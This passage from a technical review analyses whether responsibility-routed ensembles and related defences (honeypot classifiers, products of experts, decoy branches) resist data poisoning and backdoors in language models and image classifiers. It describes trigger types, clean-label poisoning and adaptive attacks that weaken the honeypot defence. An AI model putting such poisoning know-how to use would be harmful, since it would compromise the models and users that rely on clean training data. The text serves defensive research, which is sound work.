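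$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_\alpha = w_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i} L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i^\alpha}{\sum_{j=1}^M p_j^\alpha},$$

where $L_i = -\log p_i$ is the member's own loss. The responsibilities $w_i$ add up to 1. (Some formulas in the paper use weights that average 1 instead and are therefore $M$ times as large.) For $\alpha = 1$ and a gate that always gives equal shares, these are the weights $h_i$ that Jacobs and colleagues used.

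Suppose four members have losses of 0.5, 1, 3 and 6 on an example. With $\alpha = 0.8$, their responsibilities are 0.55, 0.37, 0.07 and 0.01. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, all four approach 0.25.

The same weights solve a small optimisation problem. For any shares $r_i$ that add up to 1,

$$\ell_\alpha = \min_{r}\left[\sum_{i=1}^M r_i L_i + \frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^M r_i\log(M r_i)\right],$$

and the minimum is at $r_i = w_i$. The first term is lowest when the whole example goes to the member with the lowest loss, and the second is lowest when all shares are equal. The setting $\alpha$ determines the balance between them.

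If $\alpha$ could grow without limit, only the best member would learn from each example. *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026) uses this hard form of routing. It trains several low-rank adapters at one place in a frozen language model and sends each example's gradient only to the adapter with the lowest loss, so that the adapters specialise.

Routing can become almost as hard for long texts even when $\alpha$ is at most 1, because a language model's loss on a response is the sum of its losses on the tokens. If two members differ by 0.05 per token, their losses on a 200-token response differ by 10. The worse member's responsibility is about 0.00005 at $\alpha = 1$, compared with 0.27 at $\alpha = 0.1$. A value of $\alpha$ that shares short answers among several members may therefore give each long answer to just one.

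Because each responsibility depends on every member's loss, the members have to train together. The objective is convex in the distribution over parameters but not in the members' parameters, so training may not reach the best solution.

### The shielding bound

The responsibilities limit how strongly an example can pull on a member that fits it badly. Let $L_{\min}$ be the lowest loss that any member has on the example. The sum in the denominator of $w_i$ is at least as large as its largest term, $e^{-\alpha L_{\min}}$, so

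$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\alpha L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha L_j}} \le e^{-\alpha(L_i - L_{\min})}.$$

Multiplying both sides by the size of the member's own gradient gives the shielding bound:

$$\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_\alpha\| \le e^{-\alpha(L_i - L_{\min})}\,\|\nabla_{\theta_i}L_i\|.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, a member whose loss is 1 above the lowest loss receives at most 45% of its usual gradient. This limit falls to 1.8% for a gap of 5 and 0.03% for a gap of 10. At a gap of 5, the best member assigns the recorded label about 150 times the probability that the other member does.

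Responsibility routing can protect a member even from a leverage point, which the convex robust losses could not do. In the example of the eleven rods, suppose the 6-centimetre rod is entered as 600 centimetres and measurement errors are about 1 gram. Suppose also that one member has a slope of 2 and another a slope of 0.02. The bad entry has a loss of about 700,000 for the first member and almost zero for the second, so the first member receives none of its gradient and keeps the correct slope. The second member is useless for real rods, so an average of the two predictions would be wrong by almost half.

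The factor of 1.8% overstates how much joint training downweights a poisoned example relative to a clean one. In an ensemble of eight, each member has a responsibility of 1/8, or 0.125, for a clean example that all members fit equally well. If one member fits a poisoned example and the other seven have a gap of 5, each of the seven has a responsibility of 0.016 for it. For those seven members, the poisoned example has about 13% of the weight of a clean one.

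With 100 members and the same gap, it would have 65% of the weight of a clean example, because the 99 members with a poor fit together outweigh the one with a good fit. The comparison with clean examples matters more in practice because the experiments use the AdamW optimiser. AdamW rescales each parameter's updates according to the size of its recent gradients, so shrinking all of a member's gradients has little effect on how fast that member learns.

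The gaps between members' losses also have to develop during training, because adapters of the same language model make similar predictions at first if the adapters' starting values are small. If two members' losses on a poisoned example differ by 0.1, the bound guarantees only that the gradient of the member with the higher loss is at most 92% of its usual size.

### Protection that depends on the other members

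Cordero-Encinar and colleagues describe the protection as "relative rather than absolute", and distinguish it from the robustness of a single model in classical statistics. If every member gives an outlier the same low probability, their losses are equal and the bound doesn't reduce any member's gradient. Suppose four members each give a wrong label a probability of 0.001. Each member's responsibility is 0.25, the same as if all four had given the label a probability of 0.99. But the loss gradients are much larger at 0.001, so the wrong label influences every member more than a correct one would.

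Density power divergence would still discount such a label, because its weights don't depend on other models. The shielding bound gives a similar discount only if another ensemble member fits the example. If that member fits it perfectly, the pull of a residual $s$ is at most proportional to $s\,e^{-\alpha s^2/2}$, which is rRNet's pull with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. The influence then redescends, but only while that member still fits the example.

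The paper's appendix makes a stronger claim, based on tilted risk minimisation. The $\alpha$-Rényi loss has the same formula as the tilted loss with a negative tilt, but it combines different members' losses on one example rather than one model's losses on different examples. The appendix concludes that the ensemble suppresses outliers as the tilted loss does, and removes the influence of corrupted data.

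Responsibility routing changes which members learn from an outlier, but not how much weight the ensemble as a whole gives it, because the responsibilities for every example, including an outlier, add up to 1. A negative tilt across examples, by contrast, lowers the weight of an outlier and raises the weights of the other examples. Under routing, the member with the lowest loss on the outlier has a gap of zero, so routing does not protect it, and an extreme enough outlier can dominate its training.

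### When members move apart

Since routing protects only members that differ from each other, it matters when training makes them differ. Suppose all the members are close to $\theta$, the best parameter vector for a single model, and their average is $\theta$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix that describes how they are spread around it. For a small spread, the expected loss of the ensemble is approximately

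$$\mathbb{E}[L_\theta] + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big((V-\alpha J)\,\Sigma\big), \qquad V = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 L_\theta\big], \quad J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L_\theta\,\nabla L_\theta^\top\big].$$

$V$ is the Hessian of the average loss. It measures the cost of moving members away from the best compromise. $J$ measures how strongly the individual examples pull on the model. These pulls cancel on average at $\theta$, but if they are large and point in different directions, a spread-out ensemble has some members that fit each group of examples better. Spreading in a direction $u$ lowers the loss if $u^\top(V-\alpha J)u$ is negative. The smallest $\alpha$ at which this can happen is

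$$\alpha_{\text{critical}} = \min_{u\neq 0}\frac{u^\top V u}{u^\top J u}.$$

If the model is correct, $V$ and $J$ are equal and $\alpha_{\text{critical}}$ is 1, so separating the members has no benefit when $\alpha$ is below 1.

For the mixed pile of 22 coins, suppose each member is a single estimated weight with a noise variance of 0.1, the variance within each kind. The best single estimate is 9.0 grams. The curvature $V$ is $1/0.1 = 10$. The variance of the whole pile is 1.1, so $J$ is $1.1/0.1^2 = 110$ and $\alpha_{\text{critical}}$ is $10/110$, or about 0.09. When $\alpha$ is above this value, two members close to 9 grams lower the ensemble's loss by moving apart.

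The paper works out an example with contaminated data. The input $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and the output is $\beta x$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For positive inputs, a share $\varepsilon$ of the outputs instead follows a line with slope $\beta + a$. Each ensemble member is a line whose slope can change at zero, with the same noise at every $x$.

A single model's best fit for positive inputs has slope $\beta + \varepsilon a$, a compromise between the two patterns. The most favourable direction for spreading is the extra slope on the positive side. In this direction

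$$V = \frac{1}{6\sigma^2}, \qquad J = \frac{1}{6\sigma^2} + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a^2}{10\,\sigma^4},$$

where 1/6 and 1/10 are the averages of $x^2$ and $x^4$ when we count negative inputs as zero. Dividing gives

$$\alpha_{\text{critical}} = \frac{5\sigma^2}{5\sigma^2 + 3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a^2}.$$

For $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $a = 5$, this is about 0.43. With 1% contamination it rises to 0.87, so an ensemble trained with $\alpha = 0.8$ would not benefit from spreading. With 10% contamination and bad data further from the clean pattern, at $a = 10$, it falls to 0.16.

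Above the threshold, the members agree on negative inputs and disagree on positive ones, where the contamination is. The disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't remove the error. The paper describes the ensemble in this example as a normal distribution of models, and its average prediction for positive inputs still has slope $\beta + \varepsilon a$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $a = 5$, the contamination raises the prediction at $x = 1$ by 0.5, as it would for a single model trained with least squares.

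The threshold also does not identify the cause of the disagreement. In this example, $J$ depends on the contamination only through the variance of the outputs at each input, so $\alpha_{\text{critical}}$ would be the same if the measurements for positive inputs were noisy rather than contaminated but had the same variances. A correct but unusual group of examples can also lower $\alpha_{\text{critical}}$.

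We can estimate $V$ and $J$ from the training data, though for a large model only in a few directions. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues use fixed values of $\alpha$ in their experiments, but they suggest adjusting it during training with such estimates, so that the members stay together on clean data and separate on conflicting data.

### Counting the members that learn an example

The responsibilities also suggest a way to look for poisoned data. The effective sample size of an example,

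$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^M w_i^2},$$

is roughly the number of members that learn from it. It is $M$ when all the responsibilities are equal and 1 when a single member has all the responsibility. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues expect poisoned or conflicting examples to have a low effective sample size in many cases. The table gives it for an ensemble of four members with $\alpha = 0.8$.

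| Members' losses on the example | Responsibilities | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25 each | 4.0 |
| 0.5, 1, 3, 6 | 0.55, 0.37, 0.07, 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 1, 6, 6, 6 | 0.95, then 0.02 each | 1.1 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.25 each | 4.0 |

The first and last examples have the same effective sample size, although every member fits the first well and none fits the last, so an auditor has to look at the losses too. The paper treats examples like the last one as anomalies that the ensemble can't handle by itself, and suggests filtering them out, declining to answer, or adding models that can fit them.

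Clean examples can also have a low effective sample size, so a low value doesn't prove that an example is poisoned. In an ensemble of specialists, any clean example that only one specialist handles well has a low value. Long responses also tend to have low values because small differences per token add up. The measure is probably most useful for choosing which examples a person should check first. The paper proposes it without testing how well it separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

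### Experiments with language models

The experiments in *Soft Specialists* measure specialisation and disagreement, but none poisons the training data. They compare ensembles trained with $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, using adapters for the language models Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-1.5B and Nemotron-3-8B.

The first experiment trained eight adapters per model on part of MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions on many subjects, and tested them on the rest. With $\alpha = 0$, the adapters performed similarly. With $\alpha = 0.8$, different adapters did better on different questions, mainly among those the original model had answered incorrectly. The paper measures this by dividing the probability each adapter gives the correct answer by the sum of all eight adapters' probabilities for that answer. These shares show which adapter fits a question best, but not whether it fits well, since all eight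 could give the correct answer a low probability.

The second experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people or a grading model preferred. Each adapter has a margin $\Delta_i$, which measures how much more it favours the preferred answer than the original model does. The probability in the loss is $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-0.1\Delta_i})$. The factor of 0.1 makes the routing fairly soft. Two adapters with margins of 20 and $-20$ disagree strongly about the pair, but their losses differ by only 2, so the worse one still has a fifth of the better one's responsibility.

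Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained ten adapters per model in this way on a general dataset of rated answers. They then tested the adapters on OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests, including those it should accept. Each adapter answered every prompt 12 times, and another language model judged which answers were refusals. The table gives the average refusal rate and its variance across the adapters, for prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful and for clearly malicious ones.

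| Base model | $\alpha$ | Hard prompts: refusals | variance | Malicious prompts: refusals | variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 23.2% | 0.054 | 66.2% | 0.050 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 29.7% | 0.118 | 65.3% | 0.052 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0 | 14.2% | 0.045 | 28.1% | 0.020 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.8 | 18.9% | 0.096 | 25.6% | 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0 | 44.6% | 0.060 | 67.8% | 0.047 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.8 | 48.5% | 0.141 | 71.9% | 0.046 |

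The variance at least doubled on the hard prompts for all three models but hardly changed on the malicious ones. On a third set, made up of ordinary prompts, refusals stayed below 3% and the adapters mostly agreed. Disagreement therefore increased where the right answer was least clear, which is the method's aim.

The average refusal rate on the hard prompts also rose, by about 4 to 7 percentage points, but this can explain only a small part of the increase in variance. For Phi-3-mini, the largest variance possible at the average rate rose by 17%, from 0.178 to 0.209, while the actual variance more than doubled. The adapters trained with $\alpha = 0$ already disagreed somewhat because they had different starting values. The experiment doesn't trace the additional disagreement to particular training examples, so we can't tell whether it comes from conflicting preferences in the data or from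 routing that amplifies the initial differences.

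## Whether routing makes an ensemble robust

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues suggest that responsibility routing can "quarantine" poisoned examples in a few members of an ensemble. They did not poison any data to test this, but their argument rests on three premises that we can examine separately:

1. The members' losses on a bad example differ a lot, so the shielding bound protects most of them.
2. The member that learns the bad example does not lose knowledge that the ensemble needs.
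3. That member does not decide the ensemble's predictions.

### A gap that opens and stays open

A gross error can create a gap in loss between members that are nearly identical. Suppose each member is an estimated centre with normal noise of variance 1, and two members sit at 0 and 0.1. Their losses differ by about 1 on an entry at 10 and by about 10 on an entry at 100. Tiny initial differences are therefore enough to route extreme errors, but a redescending loss can also handle those errors with only one model.

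Poison that looks ordinary creates no such gap. In a clean-label attack on an image classifier, the attacker can add the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class. Every member that recognises the class fits these pictures, so the members share them about equally and can all learn the trigger.

An ensemble can start with different members, as *Soft Specialists* does by using random starting values, but this does not ensure that the members will differ on inputs with a trigger absent from their training data.

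Another reply is to add a repulsion term that pushes the members' parameters apart. However, members with distant parameters can still make the same predictions, as in the two-layer coin model. Repulsion between predictions would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the inputs on which to compare them.

The gap also has to last until training ends. Suppose an ensemble with $\alpha = 0.8$ has two members, one of which gives a poisoned label a probability of almost 1, while the other gives it 0.01. The gap is 4.6 and the second member's responsibility is about 2.5%. Each pass through the poisoned data raises the second member's probability slightly, which narrows the gap and increases its responsibility. The clean data do not counteract this because no clean example contains the trigger. If we treat the second member's log-odds for the label as a free parameter, the member reaches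 a probability of 0.5 after about eleven times as many gradient steps as it would need alone. Routing therefore only delays the backdoor, unless training stops early or weight decay keeps the second member from learning it.

### Two members and one outlier

If the two members are now at 0 and 1, again with noise variance 1 and $\alpha = 0.8$, an outlier at 10 gives them losses of 50 and 40.5, leaving out a constant. Their responsibilities are then 0.0005 and 0.9995. Routing reduces the outlier's pull on the member at 0 from 10 to 0.005, but leaves its pull on the member at 1 at about 9, although both members fit the outlier very poorly.

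The clean data determine how far the captured member moves. If it moves all the way to 10, only one member is left for the clean examples, which adds $(\ln 2)/0.8 = 0.87$ to the loss on each of them. This arrangement has the lowest total loss when there are fewer than about 50 clean examples from a standard normal distribution, but with 100, an arrangement in which the captured member stops at about 0.47 has a lower total loss.

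The shielded member also moves, to about −0.26, even though the outlier hardly pulls on it. The captured member now fits the larger clean values better and takes more of their gradients, which leaves the shielded member with more of the smaller values. The two members average 0.11, slightly worse than the 0.10 a single model would reach. The shielding bound limits only an example's direct pull, so a bad example can still affect a shielded member by changing how the ensemble divides the clean data.

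A sufficiently extreme error leaves one member fitting only that error. When 1,000 replaces 10.0 among the eleven coin entries and the noise variance is 0.1, the best pair of members is 10.0 and 1,000 grams. The member at 10.0 is still enough to describe the coins.

An ensemble depends more on a specialist than on a member whose skills the others share. If one member handles legal questions much better than the others and poisoned examples corrupt it, the ensemble may lose that skill. This makes $\alpha$ harder to choose, because a larger value strengthens the shielding but also encourages members to specialise.

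Backdoors are less of a problem in this respect. Ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger, so a flexible network can learn the planted behaviour without forgetting anything else.

### How outliers break a mixture

In a statistical mixture, each component usually describes a separate group, so losing one does real damage. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, studied how many added points it takes. If the number of components is fixed at $s$, then $r$ outliers can carry off $r$ components for any $r < s$. The breakdown point for losing $r$ components is therefore at most

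$$\frac{r}{n+r},$$

where $n$ is the number of clean points. The reason is the same as for a routed ensemble. With normal components, each estimated centre is a weighted mean of the data, and the weights that the components give to any one point add up to 1. At least one component must therefore give an extreme point substantial weight.

Two common remedies leave this breakdown point unchanged. One replaces the normal distributions with $t$-distributions, which have heavier tails. The other adds a noise component that spreads its probability evenly over the range of the data. The noise component doesn't raise the breakdown point because an outlier stretches the range, which lowers the noise density everywhere.

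The remedies still help against errors of realistic size. Hennig fitted two components to 25 points around 0 and 25 around 5, and calculated how far away one extra point must be before one component fits only that point and the other covers both groups.

| Model | Position of the outlier |
|---|---|
| Normal components | 15.2 |
| $t$-distributions, 3 degrees of freedom | about 800 |
| $t$-distributions, 1 degree of freedom | about 3.8 million |
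| Normal components and a noise component | about 35 million |

All four models can lose a component to one added point, but only the first would do so in most real datasets.

We could also add spare components in advance to catch outliers, which is roughly what a large ensemble does. This raises the number of outliers needed to cause damage, but not in proportion to the size of the dataset. Suppose eight ensemble members each estimate one centre and we take the median of their estimates. Four extreme enough outliers in four different places can each take over one member, and if all four lie on the same side, they can move the median arbitrarily far, whether there are a hundred clean examples or a million. Four bad points are also enough to break median-of-means with eight blocks.

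Outliers that all lie in one place do less harm to a routed ensemble than scattered ones. When two groups of data are very far apart, the loss is lowest if each group's share of the members matches its share of the data as closely as possible. A cluster containing 10% of the data would therefore take only one of eight members. Tukey's biweight, by contrast, ignores scattered outliers but can break down when many outliers lie close together.

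### Making room for outliers

Hennig found that mixtures become much more robust if the number of components can grow. The usual method adds a component when it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty, so a gross outlier gets a component of its own. For the two groups around 0 and 5, it would take more than 650,000 gross outliers to make the method merge the groups, but 13 points spread evenly between 1.8 and 3.2 were enough. Hennig doubted whether this should count as a failure, because a sensible method should eventually stop dividing the data into two groups when points fill the gap.

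Letting the number of components grow is harder in practice. In Hennig's example, a dataset has three groups of 300 points and 100 widely scattered outliers, and the best solution has 103 components. Searching for it would be slow and could get stuck in many local optima. An ensemble of language models would need a new adapter for each kind of bad example, and each adapter would require more training.

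For mixtures with a fixed number of components, Hennig proposed a noise component whose density is a constant chosen in advance, so an outlier can't lower it by stretching the range of the data. With this noise component, it took three outliers at 50 to displace a component for the groups around 0 and 5, and at least 11 outliers at 500 for groups around 0 and 50.

A similar device might help when every member fits an example equally badly, a case where responsibility routing gives no protection. The device is a dummy member that never trains and gives every label a probability of 0.001. If four trained members each give a wrong label a probability of one in a million, then at $\alpha = 0.8$ the dummy takes 98% of the responsibility, leaving 2% for the trained members combined. The dummy would also take responsibility for rare but correct examples that the trained members had not yet learned,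 and it would not stop a backdoor once a member had begun to learn it.

Clustering with a fixed number of centres is a form of hard routing, in which each point affects only the nearest centre. *Robust Bregman Clustering* (Brécheteau, Fischer and Levrard, 2018) shows that one added point can break this method for a large family of distance measures, including squared distance. Discarding the worst-fitting points lets the method withstand a positive share of bad data, but it can then discard a small genuine group as noise.

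Suppose 90% of the coins in a pile weigh exactly 10 grams and 10% weigh exactly 8, and we look for two centres while discarding the worst-fitting 9.5% of entries. We then add bad entries of 1,000 grams until they make up 5% of the enlarged pile. The 8-gram coins are now 9.5% of the pile, so discarding all of them and placing the second centre at 1,000 grams gives a perfect fit. The correct centres also fit perfectly, so the method could return either pair. It therefore breaks down at 5% bad data, although it discards almost twice that share.

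Li and Vidyashankar (2025), in *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models*, change how much weight an outlier has in the whole fit. Let $g$ be the density estimated from the data, $f$ the density under the model, and $\delta = g/f - 1$. A function $A(\delta)$ determines how strongly a mismatch affects the parameters. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which the EM algorithm computes, has $A(\delta) = \delta$, while the negative exponential divergence has

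$$A(\delta) = 2 - 2e^{-\delta} - \delta e^{-\delta}.$$

Both are close to $\delta$ when the model fits well. Where the data are 1,000 times as dense as the model predicts, the first is 999 and the second is 2. Li and Vidyashankar show that bounding $A$ gives a bounded influence function and a positive breakdown point, whereas EM has unbounded influence and a breakdown point of essentially zero. Setting a minimum share for each component, a common fix for EM, does not change this.

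The method still uses responsibilities to divide the data among components, but the total weight can now differ between observations. It requires an estimate of the data's density, which is feasible for counts or single measurements but very difficult for images or text.

### What the captured member contributes

Suppose one of eight members gives a poisoned answer a probability of 0.99 and the other seven give it 0.01. With equal weights, the ensemble gives it

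$$\frac{0.99 + 7 \times 0.01}{8} \approx 0.13.$$

If the other members agree on the right answer, that answer has a probability of 0.87, so choosing the most probable answer is safe.

Sampling from the ensemble is not robust. The final predictor in *Soft Specialists* averages the members' distributions, and one way to sample from it is to pick a member at random and use it to generate the whole response. An input with the trigger would then produce the poisoned answer about one time in eight. The chance of getting that answer at least once is 51% over five attempts and 94% over twenty.

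Even the top answer is safe only when the clean members are fairly confident. If all seven spread their probability evenly over ten answers, the ensemble gives the poisoned answer 0.21 and each of the others 0.09, so the one captured member decides the result.

For numerical predictions, an equal-weight average can make routing worse than ordinary training. With two members predicting 10 and 1,000 grams, the average is 505 grams, compared with 100 for the plain mean of the same eleven entries. With eight members, one captured by the bad entry, the average is still 134, although the median is 10.0. The average exceeds the plain mean because the bad entry is one eleventh of the data but determines one eighth of the ensemble. In a larger ensemble with the lowest possible loss, its share of the members would be close to one eleventh, and the average would be about 100.

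Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities sometimes reduces the problem. In the first example, with only two possible answers, it lowers the poisoned answer's probability from 13% to 3%. But it also allows a single member to suppress an answer by giving it a probability near zero. If the captured member gave the right answer a probability of $10^{-20}$, the poisoned answer's probability would rise to 85%. A vote or a median is safer, although neither has a certified radius here, because every example can affect every member.

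We could instead drop the captured member if we knew which one it was. Checking accuracy on trusted clean data would identify a member that estimates a coin's weight as 1,000 grams, but not one with a backdoor. High responsibility for a few examples doesn't prove that a member is captured either, because useful specialists have it too. Down-weighting suspected members also requires knowing which ones are captured.

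### A component meant to absorb the poison

If developers choose which component should learn the poison before training, they don't have to search for that component afterwards. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) add a small classifier, called a honeypot, to a pretrained language model. The honeypot takes the output of the first layer as its input. Low layers mostly represent words and phrases, which is enough to recognise many triggers but not to judge the meaning of a sentence. After training, the researchers remove the honeypot and keep the main model.

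The honeypot trains on all the data with generalised cross-entropy, which multiplies an example's usual gradient by $p^{q}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded label and $q$ is 0.5. In the earlier classifiers, this loss limited the influence of wrong labels that the model fitted badly. Here the honeypot fits the poisoned examples easily, so the same weighting makes it learn mostly from them and little from the clean data.

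After one pass through the data with the honeypot alone, the main model begins training too. It uses an example only if

$$\frac{\text{honeypot's loss on the example}}{\text{main model's recent average loss}} > 0.1.$$

Poisoned examples have a very low loss in the honeypot, so they drop out. Clean examples remain, and their ratio rises further as the main model learns them and its loss on them falls. Unlike responsibilities, these weights do not give the main model a small share of each poisoned example on every pass.

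Tang and colleagues tested the method on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The main model was RoBERTa-base. In the table, attack success is the share of test reviews containing the trigger that get the attacker's label. "Limited training", the best competing defence, restricts the model's capacity, learning rate and training time.

| Trigger | Attack success: no defence | limited training | honeypot | Clean accuracy: no defence | honeypot |
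|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 100% | 16.4% | 6.6% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 52.2% | 7.7% | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 60.5% | 20.9% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 59.1% | 22.9% | 94.5% | 93.3% |

An unpoisoned model with 93% accuracy would misclassify roughly 7% of reviews anyway, so the first two attacks had almost no remaining effect. The other two attacks, whose triggers change the whole sentence, still worked about a fifth of the time. Across three datasets and four language models, no attack succeeded more than about 30% of the time.

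Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the success of the added-word attack from 6.5% to 34.6%, because some poisoned reviews got through to the main model. Raising it to 0.8 reduced clean accuracy to 67.1%, presumably because the main model then lost many clean reviews that the honeypot could also fit. Someone who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned can measure the loss of accuracy but not the attack's success, so the safe range is hard to find by testing.

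An attacker who knows about the honeypot can try to make the trigger harder to learn. Tang and colleagues tested this by using as few poisoned examples as possible, leaving half of them correctly labelled, and showing only parts of the trigger during training. Together these changes raised attack success to 24.9%, compared with 91.2% without the defence. Placing the honeypot higher in the network also weakened the defence. Attack success was below 10% for layers 0 to 3 and rose from layer 4 onwards.

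*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) uses a product of experts instead. It trains a main model together with a deliberately limited "trigger-only" model and computes the loss from the product of their probabilities. Researchers had used such products to keep models from relying on misleading shortcuts in correctly labelled data. With poisoned data, the label itself may be wrong, in which case the main model should not learn it at all.

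In the simplest version with two classes, the pull on the main model's log-odds is 1 minus the combined probability of the recorded label. Suppose the main model is undecided and the trigger-only model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99. The combined probability is then 0.99, so the pull falls from 0.5 to 0.01. On a clean example where the trigger-only model is also undecided, the pull stays at 0.5.

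The trigger-only model has to learn early and become very confident. If the main model gives the poisoned label a probability of 0.01 and the trigger-only model gives it 0.99, the product is only 0.5, and the main model still receives half of the maximum pull. But the pull tends to zero as the trigger-only model becomes more confident. In a mixture with $\alpha = 0.8$, the same main model would keep a responsibility of about 2.5% however well the other member fitted the example.

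A single absorbing model may also miss some of the poison when a dataset contains several kinds of trigger. In 2024, Graf and colleagues developed a nested version that combines several trigger-only models inside the product. This resembles adding components to a mixture so that separate components can fit different outliers.

### Absorbing poison when training starts from scratch

A pretrained language model already represents ordinary sentences well, which makes poisoned ones easier to separate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two image classifiers trained on the same poisoned photographs in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated cluster in the network pretrained on ImageNet, but were mixed with the clean ones in the network that started from random parameters.

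Zhu and colleagues then added a short branch beside a deeper network and averaged their predicted probabilities equally. Cross-entropy on this average is the $\alpha$-Rényi loss with $\alpha = 1$ and two members, so the experiment comes close to directly testing responsibility routing on poisoned data. It differs mainly in that the branches share their final classifier and have very different capacities. Under five attacks, the short branch learned the backdoor faster in the early passes and was less accurate on clean images. The deeper branch tended to place poisoned images near their true classes.

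Equal weights were not enough for a defence, because the short branch also learned some clean images and could keep the deeper branch from learning them. Zhu and colleagues therefore give more weight to whichever branch is less certain. Suppose the short branch gives the recorded label 99% and the deeper branch gives each of ten classes 10%. With equal weights, the deeper branch has 9% of the responsibility for the example. If we treat the new weights as fixed, its responsibility rises to 75%. This helps the deeper branch learn the clean images it might have missed, but it also raises that branch's responsibility for poisoned examples.

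To counteract this, the method adds penalties that make the branches use different features and give different predictions. With only those penalties, the branches could still swap roles, and the deeper one would learn the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues therefore store each branch's average features for every class from the previous pass. Further penalties keep each branch away from the other's stored averages and keep the short branch close to its own earlier direction. They discard the short branch when training ends. The method uses no clean data at any stage.

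In tests against ten attacks on four datasets and five network designs, the full method, called Trapping and Removing, reportedly did better than ten other defences while preserving accuracy on clean images. The method depends on the trigger being easier to learn than the real task. When a trigger is complicated, the short branch may not learn it reliably in the early passes, and the deeper branch, which has more capacity, can learn the backdoor instead.
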